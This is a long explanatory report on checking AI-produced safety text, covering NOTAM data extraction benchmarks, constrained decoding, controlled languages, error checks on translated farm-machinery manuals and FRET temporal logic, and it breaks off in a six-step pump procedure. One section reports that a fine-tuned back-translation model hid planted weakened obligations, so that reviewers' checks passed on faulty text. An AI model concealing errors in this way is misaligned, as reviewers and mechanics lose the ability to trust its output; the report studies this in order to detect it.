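The replacement, the NOTAM Management Service, began operating on 29 September 2025, when it distributed notices to a group of early adopters. *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Deploys Brand New ‘Notice to Airmen’* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2025) describes it as a cloud-based service with near-real-time data exchange. It is to become the single authoritative source for more than 4 million notices a year. The main cutover came on 18 April 2026. The US business aviation association had told operators that they should notice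 no difference (NBAA, 2026). In May, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Completes Phase One Overhaul* (FAA, 2026) confirmed that the FAA had shut down one of its two old systems and would retire the other later in the year.

The notices themselves have barely changed. The FAA's *NOTAM Management Service (NMS) FAQs* states that the new service does not alter the agency's NOTAM policy. Users can search, filter and sort notices, but the service does not rank them by importance. The FAA still plans to replace its domestic format with the ICAO format, and will set a date once the transition is over. Gilbert's *Notam System Update Begins at FAA, but All-caps Remain* reports that the notices are still in capital letters, although pilots, trade associations and flight-planning companies have long said that the capitals and contractions are unclear.

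The FAA supplies digital NOTAM data and expects outside companies to turn it into maps and plain-language text for pilots. The agency has made the delivery of notices more reliable, but the accuracy of the readable version depends on whoever produces it.

### How well do language models fill in the fields?

A company that wants to process notices as data often has only the text, and a few letters can greatly change a notice's meaning. In one FAA example, "RWY 02 FST 1000FT CLSD EXC TAX" means that the first 1,000 feet of runway 02 are closed, except to taxiing aircraft.

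In *NOTAM-Evolve*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models extract such information. They sampled 10,000 notices from worldwide traffic in 2024. Two expert flight dispatchers independently filled in the fields for each notice, and a third resolved their disagreements. The first two scored 0.96 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. Often the right value was not in the text. For instance, when a notice closed all of Choiseul Bay airport, the correct record had to list the runway as closed, although the notice did not mention it.

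Their system uses a small open model and looks up each airport's facilities in a database, which is where it finds that Choiseul Bay has a runway. Training runs in rounds. In each one, the model attempts the training notices, and the researchers train it further on its correct answers and on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, giving more weight to the notices it often gets wrong. Finally, the system rewrites each notice in five ways, extracts a record from each version and takes the most common result.

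An answer counted as correct only if every field and the format matched the experts' record exactly. The table gives the percentage of notices answered correctly.

| System | Lights | Airspace areas | Runways | Taxiways | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written text patterns | 37.0 | 49.1 | 44.3 | 39.6 | 42.5 |
| Small model before training | 41.0 | 48.4 | 44.6 | 49.2 | 45.8 |
| NOTAM-Evolve | 62.0 | 72.5 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 76.2 |
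| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 85.1 | 77.0 | 91.4 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.5 | 87.1 | 79.2 | 92.4 | 82.8 |

Training raised accuracy by 30.4 points, but the final accuracy matters more to anyone who would use the records, and at 76.2% almost one notice in four has some mistake. Even for runways, where the system most outperforms the commercial models, about one record in six is wrong. A different small model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 74.4% with ordinary training on correct answers, so the more elaborate method was not needed for much of the gain. The scores may also be slightly inflated, because the training loop stops when the model reaches a target accuracy on the test notices.

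Whole-notice scoring is strict because one misplaced value fails the entire record. *Knots* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same group, scored each field separately on 12,347 notices from 194 flight information regions. It reports F1, which combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of true values that the model finds. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on every category when the prompt included five worked examples. It scored 96.3% for landing aids, 91.7% for ground facilities, 84.3% for flight hazards, 84.2% for runways and taxiways, and 77.4% for airspace.

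Field scores are higher than whole-notice scores partly because a notice is correct only if every field is. If a notice had five fields and a model got each right 96% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all five right in about 82% of notices. One wrong field in a closure notice is enough to mislead a pilot.

All these models are now old, and the strongest models of late 2026 would very probably do better, although neither dataset has published scores for them. Better models would not fix another weakness, the runway prompt in *NOTAM-Evolve*, which has the model treat a partial closure as a full closure. This is cautious, since it won't lead anyone to land on a closed section, but it means that "the first 1,000 feet are closed" and "the runway is closed" produce the same record.

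### Blocking invalid values

Some of the failures in *NOTAM-Evolve* were structural, with output that did not have the required form. Constrained decoding prevents these. It restricts the model's choice of each token:

1. A program converts the required format into a set of states, each with a list of the tokens that may come next. After the name of the status field, for example, only the permitted statuses may follow.
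2. Once the model has computed its probabilities for the next token, the program sets those of all tokens that are not on the current list to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks a token, moves to the next state and continues until the record is complete.

The finished record always has the right form. Whether that makes it safer depends on what the program blocks. Mistakes in braces, field names and date formats are good ones to block because they carry no information, but a mistake in a value can.

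Suppose a model extracting the runway from the invented notice misreads the number. It gives a probability of 0.5 to runway 10/28, which XABC lacks, 0.3 to 09/27, which is correct, and 0.2 to 18/36. If the program blocks 10/28, dividing the other two probabilities by their total of 0.5 gives 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for 09/27 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for 18/36.

Without blocking, a program that picks at random according to these probabilities would name the right runway 30% of the time. Half the time it would name 10/28, which a simple lookup would catch. The remaining 20% of its answers would be wrong but pass the lookup. With blocking, it would be right 60% of the time, but errors that no lookup can find would also rise, from 20% to 40% of answers.

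The result can be worse if the model writes the number digit by digit, because the program can block only the next token. It allows "1" as the first digit because runway 18/36 exists. The model starts with "1" with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The program then blocks "0", so only "8" can follow.

| | 10/28 (does not exist) | 09/27 (correct) | 18/36 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
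| Blocking whole runway numbers | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Blocking digit by digit | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the model is right no more often than at the start, and every error now looks valid. The most likely output is the runway to which the model originally gave the lowest probability of the three.

One remedy is to constrain only the form of a runway number, look up the number the model writes, and send the notice to a person if the lookup fails. Another is to keep the restriction but record how much probability the program blocked. A blocked share of 0.5 on a runway is a strong reason to check the notice again. Permitting a value such as "unclear" would also help, if the model uses it.

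### Does a required format make the answers worse?

Researchers have also argued about whether a strict format makes models reason less well. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) started the dispute. It tested models on reasoning problems and classification tasks, with answers either in free text or in formats such as JSON, a common notation for named fields and their values. Stricter formats lowered reasoning scores but sometimes improved classification. Part of the loss arose because, in one reasoning task, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before working anything out.

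The software company .txt, which develops constrained-decoding tools, replied later that year in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts for free and structured answers had not been comparable. When it reran three of the reasoning tasks on a small model with matching prompts, the structured answers were slightly better on all three. The company had a commercial interest in that result, but Geng and colleagues (2025) also found gains of up to about 4% on the same kinds of task when they benchmarked several constrained-decoding tools.

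*CRANE* (Banerjee et al., 2025) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. A model solves hard problems partly by writing out intermediate steps, so a grammar that permits only the final answer makes it less able to solve them. The paper's method lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only where it is needed. This raised accuracy on mathematical and logical tasks by up to 10 percentage points over the alternatives. If this explanation is right, much of the harm comes from leaving no room for reasoning, and a format that includes that room should lose little accuracy.

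The worked example in *NOTAM-Evolve* follows the same order. For a closure at Denver, the model lists the airport code, the two runway directions and the lack of any aircraft restriction before writing the record. How much such reasoning helps seems to depend on the type of notice. In *Knots*, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on airspace notices from 68.5% to 72.5%, since those require working out areas and overlapping times. On runway and taxiway notices, where much of the work is reading off values, the same prompting lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 82.4% to 78.6%.

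### Record first or prose first

An author who wants both a record and a readable text can either fill in the record and let a program write the text from it, or write the text and extract a record afterwards.

EUROCONTROL's *Runway - closure (NOTAM)* sets out the first way. Its template for the text of a closure consists of the type of runway, its number, the word "closed", and "due to" with a reason if the record has one. Any notes follow. If the airport has no ICAO code, the template puts the airport's name or position at the start. It adds "unpaved" if the baseline record lists the surface as grass, gravel or something similar. For the invented closure it would produce:

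> RWY 09/27 closed due to work in progress. Equipment 40 m north of the runway until 20:00.

The coded line also comes from the record. The program derives QMRLC from the type of runway, takes the coordinates from the airport's reference point and always enters a radius of 5 miles. No language model is involved, and the same record always gives the same notice. A reviewer can therefore check the template thoroughly once and then check only the records. If a notice names the wrong runway, the error is in the record, unless a person has changed the text.

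EUROCONTROL aims for fully automatic text but accepts that some systems will let operators adjust the wording, and it warns that they may make errors when they retype it. Its guidance on the coded line also says that operators should be able to change the entries using their own judgement. A notice edited in either way needs to be compared with its record again.

The method also covers only the types of event that somebody has anticipated. EUROCONTROL lists 23 specific types, from closed aprons to unlit obstacles, and a last type called "Other", which has no template. The templates are guidelines that countries may adapt, so two countries could publish different sentences for the same record. Even where a template exists, the reason and the notes are free text that the program copies without interpreting. A language model could fill in the record from an airport's email or telephone message,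 but it could enter the wrong runway, and the template would then produce a correctly worded notice containing that mistake.

Writing the text first and extracting a record from it suits authors who start without a record, and it doesn't limit what they can say. But any mistake the extractor makes ends up in the record. *NOTAM-Evolve* is exactly right 83.6% of the time. If a checker with that accuracy extracted records from runway notices and compared them with the airport's approved data, it would wrongly flag about 16 of every 100 correct notices, and a reviewer would have to examine each one.

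The opposite mistake, passing a wrong notice, is more dangerous. If a drafting model turned "the first 1,000 feet are closed" into "the runway is closed", an extractor that treats partial closures as full ones would return the same record for both, and the check would pass. Other ways of comparing prose with a reference don't require a full record, but they also make errors.

For a routine closure, where an official already knows the runway and the times, it is better to fill in the record first. A person or program then has to check the entries, and the text is generated from them by rule. If the prose is written first, both the text and the data extracted from it can be wrong. An unusual hazard that fits no field still has to be described in a sentence.

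### From code back to prose

Pilots increasingly read notices that software has summarized, a step that neither method includes. On 14 July 2026 Jeppesen ForeFlight, which makes flight-planning software, announced ClearNOTAMs, a feature that rewrites coded notices as short plain-language summaries. The FAA leaves features like this to outside companies. Ryan (2026) reports in *ForeFlight Adds AI Summaries For NOTAMs* that the company planned to release it after that summer's AirVenture air show, first as a free trial and later for its more expensive subscriptions.

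Several AI models interpret different kinds of notice, and automated checks evaluate each summary before a pilot sees it. If no summary passes, or if a new notice has not finished processing, the pilot gets only the original. Otherwise the summary is the main text by default, and pilots can expand it to see the original alongside, put the original first, or switch the feature off.

When a ForeFlight check wrongly rejects a sound summary, the pilot falls back on the notice in the form pilots have always used, so the false alarm does little harm. Oksanen's checker created more work, because somebody had to read each sound passage it flagged in a farm machinery manual. ForeFlight can therefore use checks strict enough to reject many good summaries, if this lets fewer bad ones through. Ryan's article does not describe the checks or give any accuracy figures, so how strict they are is unclear.

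Errors that pass the checks depend on pilots to notice them. A pilot who suspects a mistake can report it, which restores the original notice for that pilot and alerts the company's reviewers. But a pilot has little reason to open the original if the summary reads well. A summary of the invented notice might be:

> Runway 09/27 is closed on 10 December from 06:00 to 18:00 UTC because of work in progress.

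The runway, date, both times and reason match the notice, so a check that compared only those fields would pass it, even though the text omits the equipment beside the runway.

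## Which errors of content can be caught, and how reliably?

A summary that leaves out the equipment beside a runway is harder to catch than one that names the wrong runway, because a program can compare runway numbers but has to interpret a sentence to find that something is missing. The seven errors in the pump instruction differ in the same way. A deterministic check is possible for each one if the source record holds the relevant fact and the text states it in a form a program can recognize.

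### A check for each error

| Error | Deterministic check | What the record must hold | Wording that simplifies the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Extract the value and compare it | The value and the step it belongs to | One sentence pattern for each kind of step |
| Unit | Compare the unit | The unit | One unit for each quantity, spelled one way |
| Opposite word | Compare the verb | The action | One verb for each action |
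| Weakened obligation | Look for "must" in each mandatory step | A mark on mandatory steps | Always "must" |
| Lost negation | Look for "not" in each prohibition | A mark on prohibitions | Always "Do not" |
| Lost condition | Look for the condition before the action | The condition and its step | Always "When" at the start of the sentence |
| Valid but wrong part | Compare the part number | The part number for this job | Always "part number", then the digits |

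The invented pump record contains almost all of this information, but real records may not. Some of Saab's engineers left whole headings out of their documents, and a program cannot check a text against a fact that nobody recorded.

A program that only compares the lists of numbers in two texts can miss an error. "Tighten the 45 bolts to 4 Nm" contains the same numbers as the correct sentence, "Tighten the 4 bolts to 45 Nm". The program also has to identify what each number measures, which it can do from the number's position if the sentence follows a fixed pattern. Without a record of the correct values, it can only test whether a value is plausible. A permitted range of 20 to 80 Nm excludes 450 Nm but allows 54 Nm, even when the correct value is 45 Nm.

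Units are hard to check because the same quantity can be written correctly in several ways. For example, 45 Nm, 45 N·m and 4.5 daNm are the same torque, and 33 lb-ft is nearly the same, so a program that accepts them all needs a conversion table and a tolerance for rounding. If the rules allow only "Nm", the program can flag any other unit as an error without converting it.

Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, tested how well fixed rules catch errors in unrestricted scientific prose. A program extracts the quantities from a sentence and its summary, checks that their units measure the same kind of thing, and looks for values that differ by a factor of ten or more. It then looks for reversed comparisons, such as "lower" for "higher", and for claims that the original does not make. On 1,500 sentence pairs in five classes,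 one correct and four faulty, the rules reached an average F1 of 0.54, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.97.

A small model that Zhang trained for the task scored 0.90, but it classified only 36.5% of correct summaries as correct when they converted units, such as giving 95 °C as 368.15 K. Further training on such conversions raised this to 98.2%. Restricting the text to one unit would have made the extra training unnecessary.

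Verbs raise the same problem. An engineer can "release", "relieve", "vent" or "bleed off" hydraulic pressure, so a program that compares free text with the record needs a list of these synonyms. If the controlled language permits only one of these verbs, the program can compare the verb in the text directly with the verb in the record, and a wrong verb such as "apply" won't match.

English also has many ways to express an obligation, such as "must", "shall", "has to" and "it is essential that". ISO (2024), the international standards body, tells writers of its own standards to use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. With a fixed scale like this, a program can compare the strength of two statements by comparing two words.

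Judging obligation without an approved version to compare against is much harder, even for strong models. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* reports tests on 488 Chinese standards containing 7,306 planted errors. No model by itself found more than 42% of the errors in obligation strength or 26% of those in terminology, while the best found 82% of the errors in scope. The scoring was strict, because a model had to name the right section and the exact type of error. The review system found fewer errors without its fixed rules, which scanned for verbs of obligation and defined terms.

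Checking a part number requires the record for the job, because a catalogue lookup accepts any bolt that exists. A check digit would help catch miscopied numbers. Suppose the manufacturer multiplies the four digits by 5, 4, 3 and 2, adds the results, and appends the digit that makes the total divisible by 11. Part 2107 gives 10 + 4 + 0 + 14 = 28, so its check digit is 5 and the full number is 2107-5. If a model swaps two digits and writes 2170-5, the total is 10 + 4 + 21 + 0 + 5 = 40, which is not divisible by 11, so a program can reject it without the record. If the model instead copies the whole number of a different part, such as 2170-9, the program accepts it.

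### The wording rules for machinery handbooks

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2019), the international standard for instruction handbooks, already requires much of this wording from manufacturers outside aerospace. Writers must use consistent units, the command form, and the same word for a particular part or action every time. They must avoid words that weaken an instruction, negative words, and words that can change the order of events, such as "after" and "before". An annex gives examples.

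| Not preferred | Preferred | Effect on a check |
|---|---|---|
| Open flap 7. (after "Close valve 6.") | Open valve 7. | Only one name to search for |
| You can turn off the device. | Switch the device off. | Any "can" or "may" in an instruction is suspect |
| Do not remove tabs. | Leave the tabs. | There is no "not" to lose |
| Unplug the cable after the power is switched off. | Two separate steps, with the power first | The condition is now a step that a program can count |

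These rules replace some errors with others. A model cannot drop the "not" from "Leave the tabs", but it can still make an opposite-word error and write "Remove the tabs". The change is worthwhile if each action has only one verb, since a program can then compare the verbs. A condition can be turned into a step when the mechanic brings it about, for example by cutting the power. This does not work for "If the gasket has a crack, replace it", because the mechanic has to find out whether the condition holds.

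ISO wrote the rules for human writers, and software that applied them literally would sometimes flag the standard's own examples. One preferred sentence, "The distance should not exceed 4 mm", contains both a negative word and the verb that ISO uses for recommendations. A company that wants to check its handbooks with software would need a stricter version of the rules. The draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the clauses on wording and adds requirements for fully digital handbooks.

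Language models can help write the checks. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model separates requirements that code can test, such as the presence of a keyword, from those that need judgement, such as tone. The system then writes a short program for each requirement that code can test and asks a model about the others.

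Such programs can fit one model's mistakes too closely. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had models write and refine small sets of Python checks, using answers already marked right or wrong. On a benchmark of software function calls, refinement raised the F1 of the checks that GPT-5.4 wrote from 30 to 85. When a different model produced the answers, the same checks scored 50. A manufacturer that changes its drafting model would therefore need to retest its checks.

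### Errors planted in farm machinery manuals

The most detailed evidence on errors in safety-relevant instructions comes from Oksanen's study of farm machinery manuals, published in October 2026. It used 12 public manuals from one manufacturer, the Kverneland Group, most of them in about 20 languages. It used ten for training and two, for a hay rake and a seed drill, for testing.

Fixed rules generated the errors in numbers and units, for example by multiplying a number by ten or replacing Nm with N. A language model inserted the other four types, and a second model rejected edits that did not produce the intended change. The English text stayed unchanged as the reference.

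The study compared two ways for an expert who reads only English to check every language version. In back-translation, a model translates the Finnish or Estonian text into English, and the expert compares the result with the original English. In direct checking, a model compares the English with the translation and outputs either "Same meaning." or "Check:" followed by the difference. Both methods used EuroLLM-1.7B, a small open model for European languages, before and after training on the manufacturer's manuals.

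The table gives the percentage of planted errors that each method detected, averaged over three training runs for the trained models. The last two rows give the percentage of unaltered and harmlessly edited passages that each method flagged, so lower is better there.

| | Passages | Back-translation, untrained | Back-translation, trained | Direct checker, untrained | Direct checker, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
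| Number | 1,094 | 97 | 93 | 26 | 85 |
| Unit | 383 | 100 | 88 | 15 | 62 |
| Opposite word | 1,098 | 70 | 60 | 17 | 93 |
| Weakened obligation | 756 | 94 | 30 | 20 | 96 |
| Lost negation | 988 | 85 | 66 | 28 | 98 |
| Lost condition | 1,013 | 54 | 56 | 3 | 97 |
| All planted errors | 5,332 | 81 | 65 | 19 | 91 |
| Unaltered passages | 2,016 | 24 | 17 | 19 | 3 |
| Harmless edits | 432 | 26 | 32 | 32 | 13 |

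### How training made back-translation worse

Training made the back-translator hide errors. In one passage of the seed drill manual, used oil "must be collected and disposed of", and the planted error changed "must" to "should" in the Estonian version. The trained model translated the Estonian back as "must be collected and sent to a disposal company". An expert comparing the two English texts would see "must" in both and conclude that the Estonian was right.

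Detection of weakened obligations fell from 94% to 30%. Oksanen also compared a sample of back-translations by hand, without knowing which model had produced each one, and found the weakened obligation in all nine from the untrained model and in none of the nine from the trained one.

The training data probably explain this. Each English sentence was the correct output for translations in about 20 languages, so the model had many chances to memorize it. Other languages also often express an obligation without a word for "must", such as by using a plain command. In 40% of the training pairs whose English contained an obligation such as "must", a faithful back-translation of the other version contained no obligation. The model could therefore learn to write "must" regardless of what the translation contained.

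As Oksanen had predicted, the effect was stronger in test passages that resembled the training manuals. The trained model hid 71% to 73% of weakened obligations in these passages and 37% to 49% in new text. In an earlier run with heavier training, detection of weakened obligations dropped to 17%.

The usual measures of translation quality did not reveal that the model concealed more errors after training. The back-translations scored 80.0 before training and 84.9 after it on COMET, a model that scores translations, so a manufacturer choosing by that score would have picked the trained model.

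To score back-translation, Oksanen replaced the human reader with rules that searched the English for the planted word or number. For lost conditions, these rules agreed with Oksanen's own reading in only 42% of cases, so the table's 54% and 56% for these errors are unreliable. The rules also counted as a miss any garbled back-translation that contained neither the original nor the planted value. Counting garbled passages as detected would make the fall smaller, from 95% to 77%, excluding lost conditions.

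Back-translation by a general model may still be useful. Oksanen cites earlier work in which physicians caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often with back-translation than with automatic quality estimates. The danger is in training the back-translator on the same kind of document it will later help check.

### What the direct checker learned

The same small model did far better when its training rewarded it for reporting differences. It trained on 17,295 passages from the ten training manuals, and about half of the passages contained a planted error. It then detected 93% to 98% of the errors in words and conditions, although a different model had planted the errors in the test.

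The checker was weaker on numbers and units, catching 79% of errors of the two types together, because it had mostly learned the particular changes in its training data, where numbers had been doubled, halved or multiplied by 1.5. In the test, it caught 86% to 95% of numbers that were ten times too large, depending on the training run, but only 4% to 55% of those ten times too small. It never detected a change from "Nm" to "N". For the pump, it would probably catch 450 Nm but could easily miss 4.5 Nm, which would leave the cover loose.

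Even when the checker flagged a unit error, it quoted the correct values in only 39% to 74% of cases, so a reviewer who read only the explanation could look for the wrong mistake.

A simple rule check, with no model, detected every planted number and unit error, which the trained checker had difficulty detecting, and flagged only 0.8% of unaltered passages. It compared the numbers and number-unit pairs in the English with those in the translation. Running it alongside the trained checker raised detection of errors other than lost conditions from 90% to 97%, while alerts on unaltered passages rose from 3.4% to 4.0%. This suggests using a program to check values and a model to check words. A larger model might need the program less, since the strongest model in Zhang's test made almost no mistakes on units.

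The rule check raised false alarms on 38% of the edits that changed only the form of a passage. It flagged all 111 changes to a thousands separator and all 47 changes to the spelling of a unit, such as "N·m" for "Nm". Those 158 edits account for nearly all of its roughly 163 false alarms. One fixed style for numbers and units would prevent most of them.

### Alerts on real translations

An alert on an unaltered passage may point to a real mistake by the human translator or to a deliberate change, made for example after complaints from customers in that country. Oksanen therefore counted false alarms only on the harmless edits, where the meaning was known to be the same.

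Oksanen examined all 20 alerts that the checker raised on 500 passages of real Finnish text from the rake manual. One identified an actual difference, a missing "whenever possible". The other 19 were false. In ten, the checker treated *tulee*, an ordinary Finnish way to express an obligation, as "should". In the other nine, it reported a missing negation where the Finnish translator had expressed the same prohibition in a positive or restrictive form.

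Oksanen also sampled 20 passages that the checker had not flagged. Two differed from the English, one because of an added word and the other because the researcher's software had paired the wrong passages. In this small sample, flagged passages were no more likely to differ from the English than unflagged ones. This is weak evidence about how the checker would treat a dangerous mistake, but it shows that a high score on planted errors does not guarantee useful alerts on ordinary translations.

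The number of alerts a reviewer would face depends on how many errors the text contains. With 100 errors in 10,000 passages, five times as many as in the earlier example, the trained checker finds 91 and misses 9. It also flags about 337 of the 9,900 sound passages (3.4%), so the reviewer must read about 428 alerts to find the 91 errors.

| | Errors found | Errors missed | Alerts on sound passages | Share of alerts that are real |
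|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained checker | 91 | 9 | 337 | 21% |
| Trained checker and rule check | 97 | 3 | 396 | 20% |

The calculation treats every alert on unaltered text as false, which the Finnish sample suggests is nearly right. It also assumes that the errors have the same types and proportions as the planted ones. If most of the errors in a text were unit errors, the checker alone would have a much lower detection rate.

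For at least half of the alerts to be real, the checker could flag at most 91 of the 9,900 sound passages, or 0.9%. Because a good manual has few errors, cutting false alerts would save reviewers more work than raising detection from 91% to 95%. Missed errors still matter more for safety than false alerts, and every passage without an alert needs the human review that standards recommend.

Both causes of the false Finnish alerts were variations in wording. In principle, a controlled Finnish with one form for obligations and one for prohibitions would remove them. If this eliminated 19 of every 20 false alerts, the 337 false alerts would fall to about 17, and 91 of the remaining 108 alerts would be real. This is a best case based on 20 alerts in one language. The approach also requires a controlled version of every target language, whereas STE covers only English.

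The study has other limits. It covers one manufacturer and one small model. People or software planted the errors in translations, so few are of the kind a language model makes when drafting text. Some planted errors were implausible, such as an instruction to transport people on the machine. Between 42% and 69% of the text in the two test manuals appeared word for word in the training manuals. The study left out tables and captions, where manuals often put torque values. Most importantly, it did not compare controlled with free wording, so it supports the case for controlled languages only indirectly, through the causes of the false alarms.

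### Turning a record back into sentences

Back-translation is safer if it uses a fixed template. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) applies this method to written rules about who may use which data in a computer system, such as a hospital's patient records. A model turns each sentence into a record of who may, must or must not do what, with which data and under which condition. A program then uses a template to write each record as a plain English sentence, and a second call to a model judges whether the original sentence supports it.

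The template copies whatever is in the record, so only the judge can still make a mistake. If the record wrongly contains "should", the sentence will too, and the template cannot restore the "must" that a trained translator might expect there.

The researchers planted 650 errors in such records, and the method found 94.6% of them. It caught every case where a permission had become a prohibition or the reverse, and 86.7% of wrong actions. It also flagged 4.5% of the unchanged records. Structural tests, which check only whether a set of rules is well formed, did much worse. When a rule gave access to more data than the sentence allowed, the structural tests from the researchers' earlier system found 9.2% of the errors and the template method found 90.8%. The wrong value was valid in itself, as with the runway that exists but is not the closed one. The earlier system also had a special check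 for this error, which found 95.0%.

Planted errors are often easier to find than natural ones, so the results on the system's own mistakes matter more. The model's records for 714 sentences contained 31 errors. The template method, with a few simple rules, flagged 75 sentences for a person to check and caught 26 of the errors. About one flag in three therefore identified an error, and many of the others identified smaller faults.

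Three of the five errors that it missed were lost conditions, probably because the judge tests whether the sentence supports the rule. A sentence that says students can register until a certain date still largely supports a rule that says "students can register". To find omissions, a checker must also check whether everything in the original sentence appears in the record. For the pump instruction, that would mean listing every condition in the source and searching for each one in the new text.

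### The missing comparison

In a direct test of controlled wording, a model would write up the same source records in ordinary English and in STE, researchers would plant the same errors in both versions, and the same checker would examine them. No such study appears to have been published for maintenance instructions or anything close to them. Two experiments from other fields compare free and restricted output, but they mainly measure how often the output is right, not how easily a checker finds errors.

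Habib and colleagues ran the same model with and without a grammar that restricted its output to the permitted record format. The grammar reduced the share of outputs too malformed for the next program to use from 4.5% to zero. But the share of sentences whose record exactly matched an expert's barely changed, at 44.1% without the grammar and 44.5% with it. Exact matching is a strict test, since two experts often write the same rule differently. The design of the format mattered more than the grammar. The same model was faithful to 95.7% of sentences when it filled in records with places for conditions and for the strength of a rule, and to 89.5% when it wrote the policy directly without them.

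*Shorter Is Not Cheaper* (2026) compares animated explanations that models wrote as free-form web code with ones they wrote in a restricted specification language. On the first attempt, all 180 free-form pages ran, while 85% to 95% of the specifications were valid. After a round of repairs, the free-form pages also passed tests of their content slightly more often, though the difference could be due to chance. Models have seen far more web code than examples of a newly invented language, which may explain the result. STE should be less of a disadvantage because it is closer to ordinary English.

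Neither experiment gives reason to expect that restricting a model's language will reduce its errors of content. There is better support for expecting checks to become simpler and raise fewer false alarms, but so far that evidence comes from studies of other questions.

### When the original is unsafe

No comparison with a reference can catch a fault in the reference itself, such as the erroneous drawing of the Beechcraft trim drum. Suppose that the approved English text for the pump gives the steps in the wrong order:

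> Loosen the 4 bolts of the pump cover. Release the hydraulic pressure.

When a model faithfully rewords or translates a two-step English instruction, every number, unit, verb and part number matches the original, and no condition or negation is missing. The checker returns "Same meaning," and back-translation gives the same two steps in the same order. Oksanen notes that such a check tests agreement with the English, not engineering correctness.

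Faithfulness checks can work against safety. If the approved text lists steps in a dangerous order and the model corrects it, the check would flag the correction as a departure from the original. A reviewer who treated the original as authoritative might then restore the dangerous order. When the two texts differ on a safety step, the alert should therefore send the reviewer to somebody who knows the machine, and the reviewer should not automatically reject the new text.

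Finding the fault without such a person requires a rule from outside the original, for example that no step may open a hydraulic part until an earlier step has released the pressure. A program can apply that rule only if it can tell from the text which steps open a hydraulic part and which release pressure.

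## When can a text be checked by logic?

A program can enforce a rule such as "release the pressure before you open a hydraulic part" only if it can reason about the order of steps. Both the rule and the procedure must therefore be written in a form with only one possible meaning. Formal controlled languages provide such a form, but STE does not, because its sentences have no fixed logical form.

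### One sentence, one formula

Attempto Controlled English removes ambiguity by choosing one reading in advance. In ordinary English, "The mechanic opens the valve with a handle" could mean that the mechanic uses a handle or that the valve has one. In Attempto, a phrase such as "with a handle" always modifies the verb, so the mechanic uses it. A writer who means that the valve has one must write "the valve that has a handle". The software also prints a paraphrase of its reading so the writer can check it.

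Attempto suits facts and general rules, such as "Every bolt is a fastener". But its verbs are in the present tense, and safe maintenance depends on the order of events. NASA's Ames Research Center and several partners built the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) for requirements that involve time. Engineers write these requirements in FRET's controlled language, FRETISH. Each requirement consists of the word "shall" and up to five main fields.

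| Field | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (optional) | The mode of operation in which the requirement applies | in maintenance mode |
| Condition (optional) | What triggers the requirement | upon leak |
| Component | Who or what must comply | Controller |
| Timing (optional) | When the response must hold | within 30 seconds |
| Response | What must be true | satisfy valve_closed |

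Together these fields give "in maintenance mode upon leak Controller shall within 30 seconds satisfy valve_closed". *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) adds another optional field for probabilities, such as "with probability > 0.99".

FRET gives even small words exact meanings. "Upon" triggers the response once, when the condition changes from false to true, while "whenever" requires the response at every moment the condition is true. If the writer omits the timing, FRET assumes "eventually", so "Controller shall satisfy valve_closed" would allow the controller to close the valve a week later.

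FRET identifies which options the writer has used for scope, condition and timing, looks up the formula for that combination, and inserts the names. It does not interpret the sentence as a language model would. The original language had 8 × 2 × 10 = 160 combinations, and the extension raised the total to 560. To test the new formulas, Mavridou and colleagues generated more than 7,000 small models of system behaviour and compared each formula's result with the expected answer from a separate program. As with EUROCONTROL's templates for runway closures, one thorough check of a formula covers every sentence that uses it.

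### The symbols of temporal logic

FRET's formulas are in linear temporal logic, which describes how facts change over a sequence of moments. The letters p and q stand for facts that are true or false at each moment.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `!p` | p is false |
| `p & q` | Both are true |
| `p -> q` | If p is true, q is true |
| `X p` | p is true at the next moment |
| `F p` | p is true now or at some later moment |
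| `G p` | p is true now and at every later moment |
| `p U q` | q becomes true at some moment, and p stays true until then |
| `p V q` | q stays true up to and including the moment when p first becomes true, or forever if p never does |

Without its scope, the leak requirement becomes:

```
(G ((!leak & X leak) -> X (F[0,30] valve_closed)))
  & (leak -> F[0,30] valve_closed)
```

The first line covers a leak that begins later. If there is no leak now and there is one at the next moment, the valve must close within 30 seconds of that next moment. The second line covers a leak already present at the start, a case that an engineer writing the formula by hand could easily forget.

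The pump rule needs the timing "before". In FRETISH it reads "Mechanic shall before bolts_loose satisfy pressure_released", which gives:

```
pressure_released V (!bolts_loose)
```

In words, the bolts must stay tight up to and including the moment when the pressure is first released. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) translates requirements for a robot that helps people dress into FRETISH, and one of them has the same form: the garment must have been put on correctly before the task counts as complete.

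### Checking a procedure step by step

Suppose that a correct procedure has six steps:

1. Stop the pump.
2. Release the hydraulic pressure.
3. Loosen the 4 bolts of the pump cover.
4. Remove the bolts and the cover.
5. Install the cover and the bolts.
6. Tighten the 4 bolts to 45 Nm.

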